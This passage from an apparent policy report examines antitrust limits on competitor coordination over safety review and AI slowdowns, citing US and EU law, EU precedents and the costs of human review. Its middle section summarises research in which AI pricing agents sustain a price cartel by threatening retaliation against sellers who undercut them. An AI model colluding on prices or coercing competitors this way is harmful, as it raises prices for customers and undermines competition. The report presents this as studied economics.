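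Most antitrust experts on a panel for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help, such as a letter in which the Department of Justice says whether it would challenge a particular plan. One panellist warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. This is a strong objection to a broad exemption, but a weaker one to a published minimum standard for review that any insurer can meet and that involves no discussion of prices. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Provides Comprehensive Analysis of Competitor Collaborations to FTC and DOJ* opposes safe harbours of any kind. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law already leaves more room for safety work than the debate suggests.

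European law is more open to such a standard. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but it exempts those that improve products or promote progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restriction is indispensable, and substantial competition remains. Constantin (2026) writes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that for a waiver "Europe has nobody to ask", and companies do normally have to judge for themselves whether they qualify.

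Two earlier cases suggest which agreements between competitors EU antitrust law allows. In 1999 the European Commission allowed washing machine makers to agree to stop producing the least efficient models, because buyers would save electricity and pollution would fall. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. A minimum standard for review resembles the first agreement if insurers remain free to exceed it. A pact to slow AI development would be harder to justify, and the EU's antitrust chief said in September 2026 that competition in AI reduces risk (Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

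### How one person can break a pact

A pact that the law allows may still collapse. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) models a market where the seller with the lowest price gets every customer. AI agents keep the price at its maximum, 1, by threatening to retaliate against any seller who undercuts it. One seller then replaces its agent with a person who follows a "no-regret" strategy, which over time earns about as much as the best fixed price would have.

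If that seller had been earning no more than the median profit, the price falls to roughly (ln N + 1)/N, where N is the number of sellers. This is 0.33 with 10 sellers and 0.06 with 100. The price falls because total profit cannot exceed 1, so the typical seller in a large market earns very little. Since the original arrangement was an equilibrium, that seller cannot earn much more by leaving it. But if prices stayed high, a no-regret seller would learn to undercut them and earn more, so prices must be low.

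The result has exceptions. The price can stay close to 1 if the most profitable seller is the one that switches, or if the AI agents can adapt to the person's strategy.

The model covers prices, not review, and an insurer that drops review does not win every customer. Still, a review pact that rests on threats could break in a similar way if one manager experimented with less review and the other insurers' software retaliated automatically. That would harm patients, whereas customers benefit when a price cartel collapses. Better monitoring and stronger penalties would make price cartels more durable as well as review pacts, so a public body should preferably handle the monitoring and penalties, and it should collect data on review without sharing data on prices.

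### Who bears the costs

Customers probably pay most of the reviewers' wages through higher premiums. If the insurer in the example has two million customers, reviewing everything adds $12.50 a year to each premium, and reviewing the selected fifth adds $2.50. Restraint by AI laboratories may leave their customers with a worse product. The plaintiffs in the September lawsuit argue that a slowdown reduces the value of paid AI subscriptions, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

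Costs that do not depend on a firm's size, such as legal advice, hurt small firms most. a16z's *Response to the FTC and the DOJ's Request for Comment* (2026) argues that uncertainty about antitrust law hurts startups most for this reason. a16z invests in startups, so it has an interest in the outcome.

Reviewing creates jobs, but the doctors who do it could otherwise see patients. At ten minutes each, a million reviews would occupy about 93 full-time doctors, while reviewing only the selected fifth would take about 19. If doctors are scarce, patients elsewhere will wait longer to see one.

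Some people may also lose a service altogether. A small lender that could afford to assess $500 loans with AI alone might not offer them if each application needed a $25 review. A regulator can count the people an unreviewed AI wrongly refused, but can only estimate how many were never offered a loan because review made lending too expensive.
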